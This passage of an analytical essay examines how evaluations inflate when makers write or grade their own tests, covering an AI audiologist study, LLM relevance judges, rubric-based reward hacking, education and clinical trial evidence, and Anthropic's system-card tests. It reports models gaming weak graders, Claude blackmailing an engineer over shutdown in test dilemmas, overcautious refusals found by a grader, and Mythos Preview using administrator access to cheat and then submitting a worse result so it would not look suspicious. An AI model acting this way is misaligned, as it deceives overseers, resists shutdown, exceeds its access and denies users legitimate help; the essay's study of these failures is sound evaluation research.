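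GPT-5 might therefore have beaten the humans on much of this rubric without any playbook, perhaps because it can quickly type long, thorough and polite answers. In that case, the rubric's role in development would explain less of the 1.35 points than it first appears to. That still wouldn't show that the AI is a better audiologist, since thorough typed answers may raise scores on this rubric more than they help patients. The comparison is also rough, because Gemini gave much lower scores than the human raters did. It gave the full system 3.01 for communication, while they gave it 4.23.

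The clearest reason for caution about relying on the rubric is in the playbook. The study lists several rules that clinicians would need to revise before anyone used the system with patients. One requires the AI to list anxiety and depression as diagnoses when questionnaire scores are high, which is outside an audiologist's usual role. Another bars it from recommending urgent treatment for a sudden symptom that a specialist has already seen, even if the patient is getting worse. Both rules were still in the playbook at the end of development. Yet the AI clearly failed the rubric's item on referring patients onward in only one case, compared with 17 for the humans.

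### A test that would settle it

Reassessing the 116 consultations that the raters have already scored could resolve some of the doubt. Audiologists who have seen neither the rubric nor the playbook could write new criteria, and other audiologists could apply them and say which of the two clinicians they would send a relative to. A simpler check would compare each diagnosis with the one recorded in the case file. The rating interface hid this kind of information, so the raters apparently judged diagnoses without knowing the recorded answer.

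Measuring the playbook's contribution would require new consultations from two more groups: the same AI system without its playbook, and human audiologists who had read the rubric and practised with the simulator. Independent raters would then score all four groups on both the original rubric and the new one.

Suppose the playbook adds 0.8 points on the original rubric. If it adds nearly as much on the new one, the developers have found a good way to improve consultations. If it adds only 0.1, most of the improvement was rubric gain, as defined in the earlier model of inflated scores. And if the briefed human clinicians catch up with the AI, its original lead came largely from knowing the rubric. A clinical trial would still be needed to show how well real patients understood the advice and whether they followed it.

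Outsiders can't do the re-rating on their own because the developers have not released the transcripts. Three of the study's seven authors work for Orka Labs, a company that develops hearing technology, and a fourth is an intern there. The two lead authors, both employees, worked on the software and the statistical analysis. The team discloses these ties and reports that it fixed its analysis plan before anyone rated a transcript, but it did not register the plan publicly. There is no sign of misconduct, but people with a stake in the product were involved in every stage, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

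### The same loop in search

In the audiologist study, the system learned from feedback based on the rubric. A search engine can go further and use the judge itself to decide which results to show.

BM25, the keyword-search method mentioned earlier, shows why this is a problem. It ranks documents by how often they contain the words in a query, giving more weight to rare words. Suppose someone searches for "how long does opened pesto keep", and the evaluators define the relevant documents as BM25's own top 20 results. BM25 then gets a perfect score by definition. A better search engine might replace eight of those results with more useful pages, such as one explaining that basil sauce lasts five days in the refrigerator. It would score 60%, because only 12 of its 20 results are on BM25's list. The score measures resemblance to BM25, so replacing a BM25 result with a more useful page lowers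 it.

Nobody would accept that evaluation, but the same mistake is harder to notice when the judge is a language model, because an LLM judges relevance much better than BM25 does. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this mistake with 60 systems from a 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search. Both people and Umbrela, an LLM judge, had labelled documents for relevance.

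The two sets of labels initially produced similar rankings of the systems. Agreement was 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings, and only 8% of pairs of systems were ranked in opposite orders. The researchers then reordered every system's results to put the documents Umbrela rated highest at the top, as a developer might do by building the judge into a search engine. This improved the results when they were scored with the human labels.

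But Umbrela's labels no longer reliably identified the best of the improved systems. Agreement with the human ranking fell to 0.63, and the share of disputed pairs rose to 18%. Among the top 20 systems, where the ranking matters most to researchers, agreement was only 0.44. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, which suggests near-perfect search results, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

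This is an extreme case, because the same labels both reordered the results and graded them. A real search engine would more likely use a similar judge than an identical one. Reordering probably also made the systems more alike, which would have made them harder for any judge to rank. Neither point explains why the scores were so inflated, though. One of the original systems, which had a built-in LLM judge, had already shown a milder form of the problem, scoring 0.81 with Umbrela's labels and 0.63 with human ones.

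The same change caused both the improvement and the inflation, so a developer who checks only that the system really improved won't notice that the score has become unreliable. To catch this, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends comparing the judge with fresh human labels in every round of testing.

### Training against a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores new answers against the rubric at each of hundreds of steps, and the model is trained on those scores. The training score is therefore almost certain to rise, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* calls it "by itself uninformative" about whether the model has improved.

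Developers who train a model against a rubric often use a cheap grader because it has to mark every answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

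With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new marks at the first check and 65% by the end of training. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With gpt-oss-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

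In about a third of the false marks, a criterion required several things and the answer included only some. In another third, the grader gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. Most of the rest went to answers that were on topic but did not make the required point. The mix of mistakes was similar for both graders, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many as the other.

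The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The model trained with GPT-4o mini reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120B was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316. The training score was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop early.

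*Rubric Dropout* found a similar pattern with newer Qwen models. GPT-4o mini was again the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the independent one. On a difficult set of HealthBench questions, the 8B model's score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. Its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The drop on science questions was much larger, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. The table gives Claude's scores for all three model sizes:

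| Model | Medical: best score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Over the same late steps, the models averaged between 93% and 98% on the reward they were training for.

As a remedy, the researchers left out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on the same easy marks every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8B model's average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. This slowed the decline, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

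These two studies are not fully independent, because both come mainly from Scale AI, share an author, and used the same weak training grader. The independent graders were also language models, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives the training grader known biases on purpose, so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit a bias without having to trust a second grader's opinion of the answers.

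A better grader prevents much of this, but it can't correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges compare the model trained with gpt-oss-120B with the original model. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges without a rubric may have had biases of their own, but the result should still worry the chatbot team, whose criteria also reward answers for what they include.

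Rubric training does not always go wrong. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* reported gains that held up with judges that had no rubric. The trained system also got better at finding the right documents, which could be measured without a judge. Its training reward included signals from document retrieval as well as the rubric, which may have helped. The AI audiologist was optimised far less than these models, so it is less likely to have learned strange ways to earn marks. Its rules can also be read directly, unlike the habits hidden in a trained model's weights.

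### Training on cases like the test

A company can also train a model on situations that closely resemble its own test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with tests of "agentic misalignment". These tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests the researchers used.

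The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate on the test only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

Anthropic also had an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour and did not resemble the training data, but training on the dilemmas did not improve its results. This closely parallels Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils, with the audit in place of schoolwork. If training had made the model more ethical in general, both results should have improved. Only the score on the practised test rose, so the model had probably learned to handle that kind of dilemma and little else.

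The researchers then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In this data, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave careful advice that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data matched the improvement on the original test that had previously taken 85 million. The model also did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on dilemmas like the test. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of these texts were related to blackmail.

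The same gap appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it shows why a test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less reassuring than the later models' because only Haiku 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

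Anthropic wrote the test, the constitution and the training data, and it also ran the audit. The audit was separate from the training data but relied on the same company's ideas about good behaviour, so a failure that nobody at Anthropic has thought of may be missing from both. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their evaluations don't detect.

This shared origin makes the success of the broader training less certain than the failure of the narrow training. A blind spot common to the training and the audit would tend to make their results agree, so it is unlikely to explain why the audit showed no improvement after the narrow training. Anthropic also had little to gain from reporting that one of its fixes had failed to carry over. For the broader training, however, Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, and the audit may favour behaviour that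 fits it too. An outside group could check this by running its own audit on the models from both kinds of training.

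## Makers' own measures in education, medicine and psychotherapy

The AI audiologist is one system with one rubric, and Anthropic's experiments all involved Claude. Studies like these can show that a maker's own measure probably inflated a result, but not how much such measures usually inflate results. Estimating that takes many trials in which some results come from the makers' measure and others from an independent one. AI researchers have very few such trials, while education researchers have hundreds. The comparisons in education mostly concern who wrote the test, which corresponds to the rubric. Medical researchers have better evidence about graders, because in some trials two people assessed the same outcome and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received.

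### Tests that match the lessons

Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, distinguish treatment-inherent tests, which cover material taught only to the group receiving the intervention, from treatment-independent tests, which cover material both groups had a chance to learn. They imagine a researcher who has some classes learn biology by repeating famous experiments, such as Pasteur's disproof of spontaneous generation, while others do ordinary laboratory work. A test on Pasteur's experiment would be treatment-inherent, and the first group would easily outscore the second because nobody taught the second group about it.

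A positive effect on a treatment-inherent test shows that pupils learned something from the lessons, but not that the content was worth teaching or the method was a good way to teach it. Suppose a school adds Latin, and the lessons have an effect of 2.0 standard deviations on a Latin test and 0.0 on a test of English vocabulary. A reviewer looking for ways to improve vocabulary should not average the two and credit Latin with an effect of 1.0.

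At the time, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research for schools, averaged results from treatment-inherent and independent tests together. Slavin and Madden took the studies in three of its reviews and separated the results by type of test. In seven studies of mathematics programmes, the average effect was 0.45 on treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 on independent ones. An effect of 0.45 means that the average pupil in the programme did better than about 67% of the comparison pupils, while −0.03 means that the programme made essentially no difference. In ten reading studies, the figures were 0.51 and 0.06. Five studies in each subject used both kinds of test, and the gap was about as large within those studies, so it can't be explained by better programmes happening to use their own tests.

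One of the reading programmes was Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. One study used the same tests to compare it with two alternatives. Daisy Quest had an effect of 0.85 when compared with mathematics and drawing software, but −0.46 when compared with teachers who taught the same sounds without a computer. The software was therefore better than no teaching about sounds, as expected, but worse than teachers. Daisy Quest still received the Clearinghouse's highest rating, mostly because of comparisons with children who had learned nothing about sounds.

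This is a small set of studies, and Slavin and Madden themselves decided which tests were treatment-inherent. They had already argued for excluding such tests and had created a reading programme, Success for All, so they weren't disinterested. But they published their rules. The most important is that if only the treated group learned a skill, every test of that skill is treatment-inherent, whoever wrote it. A standardised algebra test would count if the comparison pupils had not yet started algebra.

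### How large the difference is

Larger reviews have found smaller but still substantial gaps. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. These features probably go together, since a small research team is more likely to write its own test, so the choice of test may not account for all of the doubling.

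In an article for HuffPost, Slavin described Marta Pellegrini's analysis of every reading and mathematics study that the Clearinghouse had accepted for review. The average effect was 0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests. He was responding to a colleague who had asked why a reliable, valid test should not count just because a researcher made it. Slavin replied that test manuals report whether scores are consistent and agree with other tests of the same subject, but not whether the test is fair to two groups that have had different lessons, which is the kind of validity an experiment needs.

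The most careful analysis, Wolf and Harbatkin's *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (2023), covers 373 Clearinghouse studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral. Wolf and Harbatkin found larger effects on makers' tests than on independent ones, even after controlling for study quality and type of programme. They also concluded that the two kinds of test measure "partially but minimally overlapping" qualities. If they are right, a school can learn rather little from a programme's results on its makers' test about how it will do on other tests.

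The table compares the gaps, measured in standard deviations. Its last row comes from Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026), which also reports Wolf and Harbatkin's range.

| Analysis | What it compared | Extra effect on makers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slavin and Madden | Five mathematics studies that used both kinds of test | 0.46 |
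| Slavin and Madden | Five reading studies that used both kinds of test | 0.46 |
| Pellegrini | Clearinghouse studies of reading and mathematics | 0.33 |
| Wolf and Harbatkin | Tests within the same Clearinghouse study | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Gilbert and Soland | 54 effects from 32 randomised trials | 0.14 |

The first four rows all draw on the Clearinghouse's collection, so the five results are not independent. Gilbert and Soland used a different sample, but an unusual one, because it could include only trials with public data on each pupil's answer to each question. Still, every analysis found larger effects on makers' tests, and even a difference of 0.14 is large for education. The average effect in that sample was only 0.10 on independent tests and more than twice that on makers' tests.

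Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared evaluations of the same programme. When the developer had carried out or funded the evaluation, the effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent evaluations. They found some evidence that developers were more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. This problem is separate from the use of tests that favour the programme, and an independent test would not fix it, because the developer could still decline to publish.

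### Gains on particular questions

Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches three of the ten words on its makers' test. Pupils improve by 50 percentage points on those three words and by 5 points on the other seven, because the programme has also made them slightly better readers. The average gain is 18.5 points. On a test of ten words that the programme doesn't teach, the gain would be 5 points. The other 13.5 points reflect real learning, but only of the three taught words.

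Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, give a formal version of this. In simplified form:

expected score on a question = question's sensitivity × pupil's ability + question's easiness + extra gain on that question

The last term applies only to treated pupils. A programme can raise scores by improving the ability being tested, which psychologists call impact, or by producing extra gains on particular questions, which they call differential item functioning. Impact should appear on any test of the same ability, while the extra gains appear only on tests that include those questions. In the earlier model of an inflated score, these extra gains would be part of the rubric gain.

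Halpin and Gilbert separate them by comparing two estimates of a programme's effect. The usual one averages the gains on all the questions. The other gives less weight to questions whose gains are far from the typical gain, and no weight to extreme outliers. In the vocabulary example, it would ignore the three taught words and give an estimate of 5 points. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the reported effect depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

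The method can correct the estimate only if fewer than half of the questions have extra gains. Halpin and Gilbert checked this by simulating a 16-question test and a programme with no impact, whose pupils had seen some of the questions beforehand. The outlier-resistant estimate stayed fairly close to zero until about eight of the 16 questions were compromised. After that, the method treated the compromised questions as typical and the sound ones as outliers. The two estimates still differed, so a researcher would know that something was wrong but not which questions to trust.

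In real data from 22 trials, the two estimates clearly differed for eight of the 34 tests used. At least a tenth of the questions were outliers in 13 of the tests, while 11 had none. Tests with larger reported effects tended to have more outliers. In Halpin's *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, a later summary of the project, one effect fell from 0.157 to 0.055 once the outlying questions no longer influenced the estimate. Gilbert and Soland cite another trial in which removing one question cut the effect by 40%.

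It is less clear how much of the gap between makers' tests and independent tests this explains. In the 34 datasets, the gap was 0.30 standard deviations, and it halved to 0.15 after Halpin and Gilbert adjusted for the difference between their two estimates. The remaining 0.15 was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true gap could have been zero or as large as the original. Only 11 of the tests were independent, and five of those came from one study. Halpin later put the share explained at 68%. Gilbert and Soland, using more trials, found that adjusting for variation between questions reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, about 15%.

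Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Halpin and Gilbert explain each reported effect by how much it changes when outliers are downweighted. Large effects have more room to change, so this adjustment may remove some of the gap whatever its cause. Gilbert and Soland use the spread of gains across a test's questions, which can miss tests that match the lessons. If a programme's makers write every question to match their lessons, scores may rise by similar amounts on all of them. The spread will be small and the test will look sound, even if pupils would show no gain on anyone else's questions. The share of the gap due to tests matching lessons could therefore be well above 15%, but this kind of data can't show how far above.

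An unusually large gain on one question isn't always a sign of teaching to the test, either. In one vocabulary test from Gilbert and Soland's sample, the effect on the word "settle" was over 3 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.5, yet the programme reportedly had not taught that word directly. Uneven gains can also be informative. Halpin and Gilbert mention research on a common class of antidepressants, whose effect on depression questionnaires comes mostly from questions about mood and much less from those about physical symptoms such as appetite. A doctor would want to know that, and it fits what the drugs do in the brain.

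The chatbot team could look for the same pattern by listing its gain on each criterion. If three criteria account for nearly all of the gain and repeat instructions in the system prompt, they are the equivalent of the three taught words. But if all ten criteria paraphrase the prompt, they may all improve together, so similar gains across the list should not reassure the team.

### When an independent test is too broad

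Makers of educational programmes can reasonably reply that an independent test may include too little of what they teach to detect a real effect. Suppose a programme spends six weeks on fractions, and the independent measure is a state mathematics test in which three of the 50 questions involve fractions. The programme raises pupils' success on fraction questions by 20 percentage points and changes nothing else. The total score rises by 1.2 percentage points, which a study of a few hundred pupils would probably miss. A fair test made up entirely of fraction questions would show the full 20 points.

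Halpin and Gilbert call this "wash-out" and simulated it too. With a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the average effect fell to 0.2 when half of the test's questions had nothing to do with the lessons. A smaller effect on an independent test is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The state test understates the effect if the programme claims to improve fractions, while the fractions test overstates it if the claim is about mathematics as a whole.

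To find out whether breadth explains the whole gap, researchers need independent tests as narrow as the makers' own. Wolf and Harbatkin partly addressed this by dividing independent tests into broad ones, which cover a subject, and narrow ones, which cover a specific part of it. Effects on makers' tests were still larger than effects on the two kinds of independent test combined. However, many studies do not publish the makers' tests, so Wolf and Harbatkin could not classify those by breadth, and some may be narrower than any independent test.

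Daisy Quest offers a smaller but cleaner comparison. The effect was 0.85 when the comparison children had not learned about sounds and −0.46 when they had. The tests were equally narrow in both cases, so the change came from giving the comparison group a chance to learn what was on the test. One study can't settle the matter for the whole field, but this one shows that a narrow test can be fair if both groups have had the relevant lessons.

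The chatbot team could also use this reply against an unsuitable independent evaluation. A system prompt about uncertainty should barely affect a general knowledge benchmark, so an unchanged score would prove little, as with the state mathematics test. Criteria about uncertainty written by outsiders who hadn't seen the prompt would be fairer. Wolf and Harbatkin's answer to makers who would rather avoid outside tests altogether is that schools are ultimately responsible for results on independent measures. Chatbot buyers are in much the same position.

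### The Clearinghouse's current rules

The What Works Clearinghouse has since become stricter. Its handbook sets four standards for a measure. It must appear to measure what it claims to, give consistent results, be collected in the same way for both groups, and not be "overaligned" with the programme in a way that gives one group an unfair advantage. A study fails the review if none of its measures meets all four standards, even if the pupils were properly randomised.

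The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) separately requires a study's main findings in literacy, mathematics and general achievement to come from independent measures. Reviewers record results from other measures as supplementary findings, which do not count towards a programme's rating. A measure is not independent if the programme's developer made it, or if the study's authors made it, unless, in the authors' case, other research teams have used it apart from the programme. The Clearinghouse looks for at least two such studies by teams that share no members and include no developer of the programme.

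This is a sensible compromise between averaging all results together and discarding those from makers' own tests. A developer can still publish a result on its own test, and readers can see it alongside results on independent tests. Under this rule, independence depends on both the measure and the programme being evaluated. A developer's test counts as independent when someone uses it to evaluate another developer's programme, and a researcher's test can become independent once enough other people have adopted it.

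The independence requirement does not cover science, where makers' tests have also produced much larger effects. Halpin and Gilbert cite a meta-analysis of science programmes in which the difference was 0.27 standard deviations. Reviewers must also compare a test with the lessons to judge whether it is overaligned, which is hard if the authors have not published the test. The Clearinghouse's leaders once defended including treatment-inherent tests, arguing that alignment is a matter of degree and nobody can draw a clear line. They were right that it is a matter of degree. This may be why the current rule relies so heavily on authorship, which reviewers can check much more easily than alignment.

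### Assessors who know the treatment

Medical trials often use outcomes that need judgement, such as how well a patient can move an arm. An assessor who knows that the patient received the new treatment may see more improvement than a blinded assessor, who does not know which treatment the patient received. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones is a poor way to measure this bias, because trials that blind their assessors may also be better run in other ways.

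Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting trials in which both kinds of assessor had judged the same outcome. The treatment and the measure stay the same, so a systematic difference between the two results must come from the assessors, just as it would come from the graders if two of them scored the same stored model outputs.

A 2016 review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reports that for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose that 50% of untreated patients do badly, and blinded assessors find that 44% of treated patients do. Unblinded assessors who agreed about the untreated patients would typically report about 33% for the treated patients, which would increase the apparent benefit from 6 percentage points to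 about 17.

On rating scales, unblinded assessors reported effects 0.23 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.40) than blinded assessors did. When the outcome was the time until an event, such as a relapse, their hazard ratios (which compare how quickly events occur in the two groups) were 27% lower, making the treatment look better. The intervals are wide and the bias varied from trial to trial, so these averages would be a poor correction for any single trial.

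The same review found no overall difference (a ratio of 1.01) in four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Those studies compared separate trials, so the result is weaker evidence, but it makes sense because an assessor's hopes have little influence on objective outcomes such as survival. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found signs of bias in comparisons covering more than 1,500 separate trials, but rated that evidence as low in certainty. It gave a higher rating to just three studies, which used a modest number of double assessments within trials and so avoided the many differences between separate trials.

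Patients who knew their treatment also exaggerated its benefits, by 0.56 standard deviations in their own reports, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review. That is more than twice the figure for assessors using rating scales, although the two figures come from different sets of trials.

Medical researchers have long known that assessors can be biased when they know who received which treatment, but many trials still don't guard against it. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 258 trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. In 125 of them, someone had to assess the main outcome, and at least some of the people involved knew who had received which treatment. Only about a quarter of those 125 reports stated that the assessor was blinded. Even when a treatment can't be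 hidden from patients, a trial can usually find an assessor who hasn't been told who received it.

### Researchers who believe in the treatment

Psychotherapy researchers often test a therapy that they invented, trained in or have publicly defended. This is called researcher allegiance, and reviewers usually infer it from what the researchers have published. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder et al., 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of .26 between researchers' allegiance and the results for the therapy they favoured, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results. The correlation also depended on whether the reviewers already believed in allegiance bias, which suggests that research on bias can itself be biased.

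Such a correlation has several possible causes. Researchers may come to favour a therapy because it works. They may also deliver it better than sceptics would, compare it with a weak version of a rival, choose measures that suit it, or assess its patients generously. Munder and colleagues tested the first explanation in 2012 using comparisons between therapies for post-traumatic stress that earlier research had found about equally effective. Allegiance still predicted which therapy did better, so researchers' tendency to favour therapies that work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

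The contrast is starker in crime prevention. Petrosino and Soydan (2005) analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people reoffending. The average effect was about 0.47 standard deviations when a programme's developers also evaluated it, and about zero when outsiders did.

Eisner (2009) described two explanations for results like these. On the "cynical view", developers' results are inflated because their interests bias the study. On the "high-fidelity view", developers get better results because they run their programmes with well-trained staff and close supervision, while outsiders often test a diluted version. Both could be true. Reoffending figures often come from police or court records, which a generous assessor has less influence over, so better delivery is a serious possibility here. Selective reporting is a serious possibility too, since a developer can choose which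 follow-up period to emphasise or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

The distinction matters because better delivery would actually reduce crime among people in the developer's trial, even if a busy probation office could not repeat the result. A biased measure would only make the programme look more effective. Neither Petrosino and Soydan's comparison nor the finding that developer-funded education studies had effects 1.7 times as large shows which explanation is right, because in both cases different people received the programme under different conditions.

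Comparisons within a single study can separate the effect of better delivery from the effect of how outcomes are measured. When the same pupils take both a makers' test and an independent one, they have had the same lessons from the same teachers, so better delivery can't explain why one effect is larger. That leaves only differences between the tests themselves, including their breadth and how closely they follow the lessons. Wolf and Harbatkin's within-study gap of 0.24 to 0.32 is therefore more useful here than any comparison between studies. Similarly, when blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome in the same trial, the developer's skill affects both judgements, so it can't explain a difference between them.

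### Applying these estimates to AI

The direction of these findings probably carries over to AI evaluation, but the numbers don't. A chatbot can improve on particular criteria just as a pupil can improve on particular words, and graders have more room for favouritism when a criterion needs judgement. The rubric gain could be larger for a chatbot, because it follows a short system prompt almost every time, whereas pupils forget or ignore much of what they hear in lessons. In the chatbot team's invented figures, the rubric gain was 2.5 points and the standard deviation was 2, so the inflation was 1.25 standard deviations, several times the average gap in education. The assessors' 0.23 is also a poor guide, because it reflects what people hoped to see, whereas a language model's bias may come from familiar wording or shared mistakes. The high-fidelity view is harder to defend in AI, because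 an outside team can run the same model with the same prompt and settings, or grade the same answers. A developer whose score falls under an independent rubric therefore can't easily blame poor delivery, but could still object that the rubric is too broad, as the makers of the fractions programme might.

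## AI companies' evaluations of their own models

When Anthropic announces a model, it publishes a system card, a report on how the model did in tests. Anthropic runs most of these tests itself, and some of them measure qualities that it also defined and trained for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of how closely Claude follows its constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution, used it in training, chose which parts to test and had another Claude model grade the results.

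Some circularity is unavoidable here because the test measures adherence to Anthropic's own constitution. If the grader understands the constitution, the test can fairly show whether Claude behaves as Anthropic intended, but not whether those intentions were right. People may well read a rising score as evidence that they were.

### Testing Claude against its constitution

Anthropic picked 40 areas where the constitution's guidance is specific enough to differ from what any well-behaved model would do. For each area, an investigator model received the guidance, a description of the usual response and an explanation of how the two differ. The investigator then invented a situation that forced the model under test to choose between them. It could write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results, and go back to try a different approach. About 25 attempts per area produced roughly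 1,000 transcripts for each model.

A "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.6, one without the usual safeguards, then scored every transcript on 15 dimensions, such as honesty, harm avoidance and "overall spirit". Scores ran from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. For each dimension, the grader received the relevant text from the constitution and brief advice on applying it.

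Mythos Preview beat Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on eight dimensions, including overall spirit, and was statistically tied with the next-best model on the other seven. The averages are hard to interpret because a zero can mean either that the response was unremarkable or that the conversation never touched on that dimension. If a tenth of a model's conversations touched on a dimension and scored +2 each, its average would be 0.2. A model that behaved identically but had such conversations twice as often would average 0.4.

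Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but it scored Mythos Preview above itself on those eight dimensions. Simple favouritism towards its own answers would have had the opposite effect. Anthropic raises the more serious possibility that a model scores well because it reasons about situations the same way its grader does.

Suppose the constitution is meant to make Claude answer medical questions frankly, but Claude models have learned to read the relevant passage as a reason to send people to a doctor. The new model recommends a doctor, and Opus 4.6, grading the answer against the passage, misreads the passage in the same way and awards +3. As in the pesto example, the grader can make this mistake without favouritism.

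The grader did detect some faults that Claude models might be expected to share. Among Mythos Preview's lowest-scoring transcripts, Anthropic found overcautious refusals to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and to discuss published virology research. In others, the model gave in too easily when a user kept pressing it about its values. These examples don't show which faults the grader missed.

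Anthropic also describes each grader as "concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal". Training with these graders might be a good way to improve later models, but a high score from the same graders would then be much weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in the rubric-training experiments.

### What the self-preference test covers

Anthropic doesn't think the grader's biases affected the constitution scores much, and it cites its tests for self-preference. In the Mythos Preview version of these tests, each Claude model graded transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, and the researchers measured how much more lenient the grader was when the prompt named Claude.

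The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt included a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed a noticeable bias in three of the four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

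This test is well designed to measure the effect of a label, because a small Haiku-class model that was not among the graders wrote all the transcripts, so no grader was grading its own writing. But the test therefore leaves out any preference for familiar writing or reasoning, which the experiments on self-grading suggest is often more important when work is unlabelled.

A label bias would probably have done little harm in the constitution test, because all four models were Claude models and equal leniency towards them would have cancelled out. The main danger was that the newest model and the judge would share a mistake that the older models didn't make. Anthropic could have checked for this by having people who know the constitution well grade a random sample of the same transcripts.

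### Reviewing only what the grader flags

A person did review some of a model's grading in another part of the Mythos Preview assessment. Anthropic was checking for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests on a scale of 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging and for anything else concerning. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern.

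There were 20 of these, some of them segments of long transcripts, and only one showed real sandbagging-related behaviour. Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task. It could have submitted an almost perfect result, but it submitted a slightly worse one because perfection "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic points out that the model was apparently trying to hide its cheating, not its ability. That seems right, but the concealment is still worrying.

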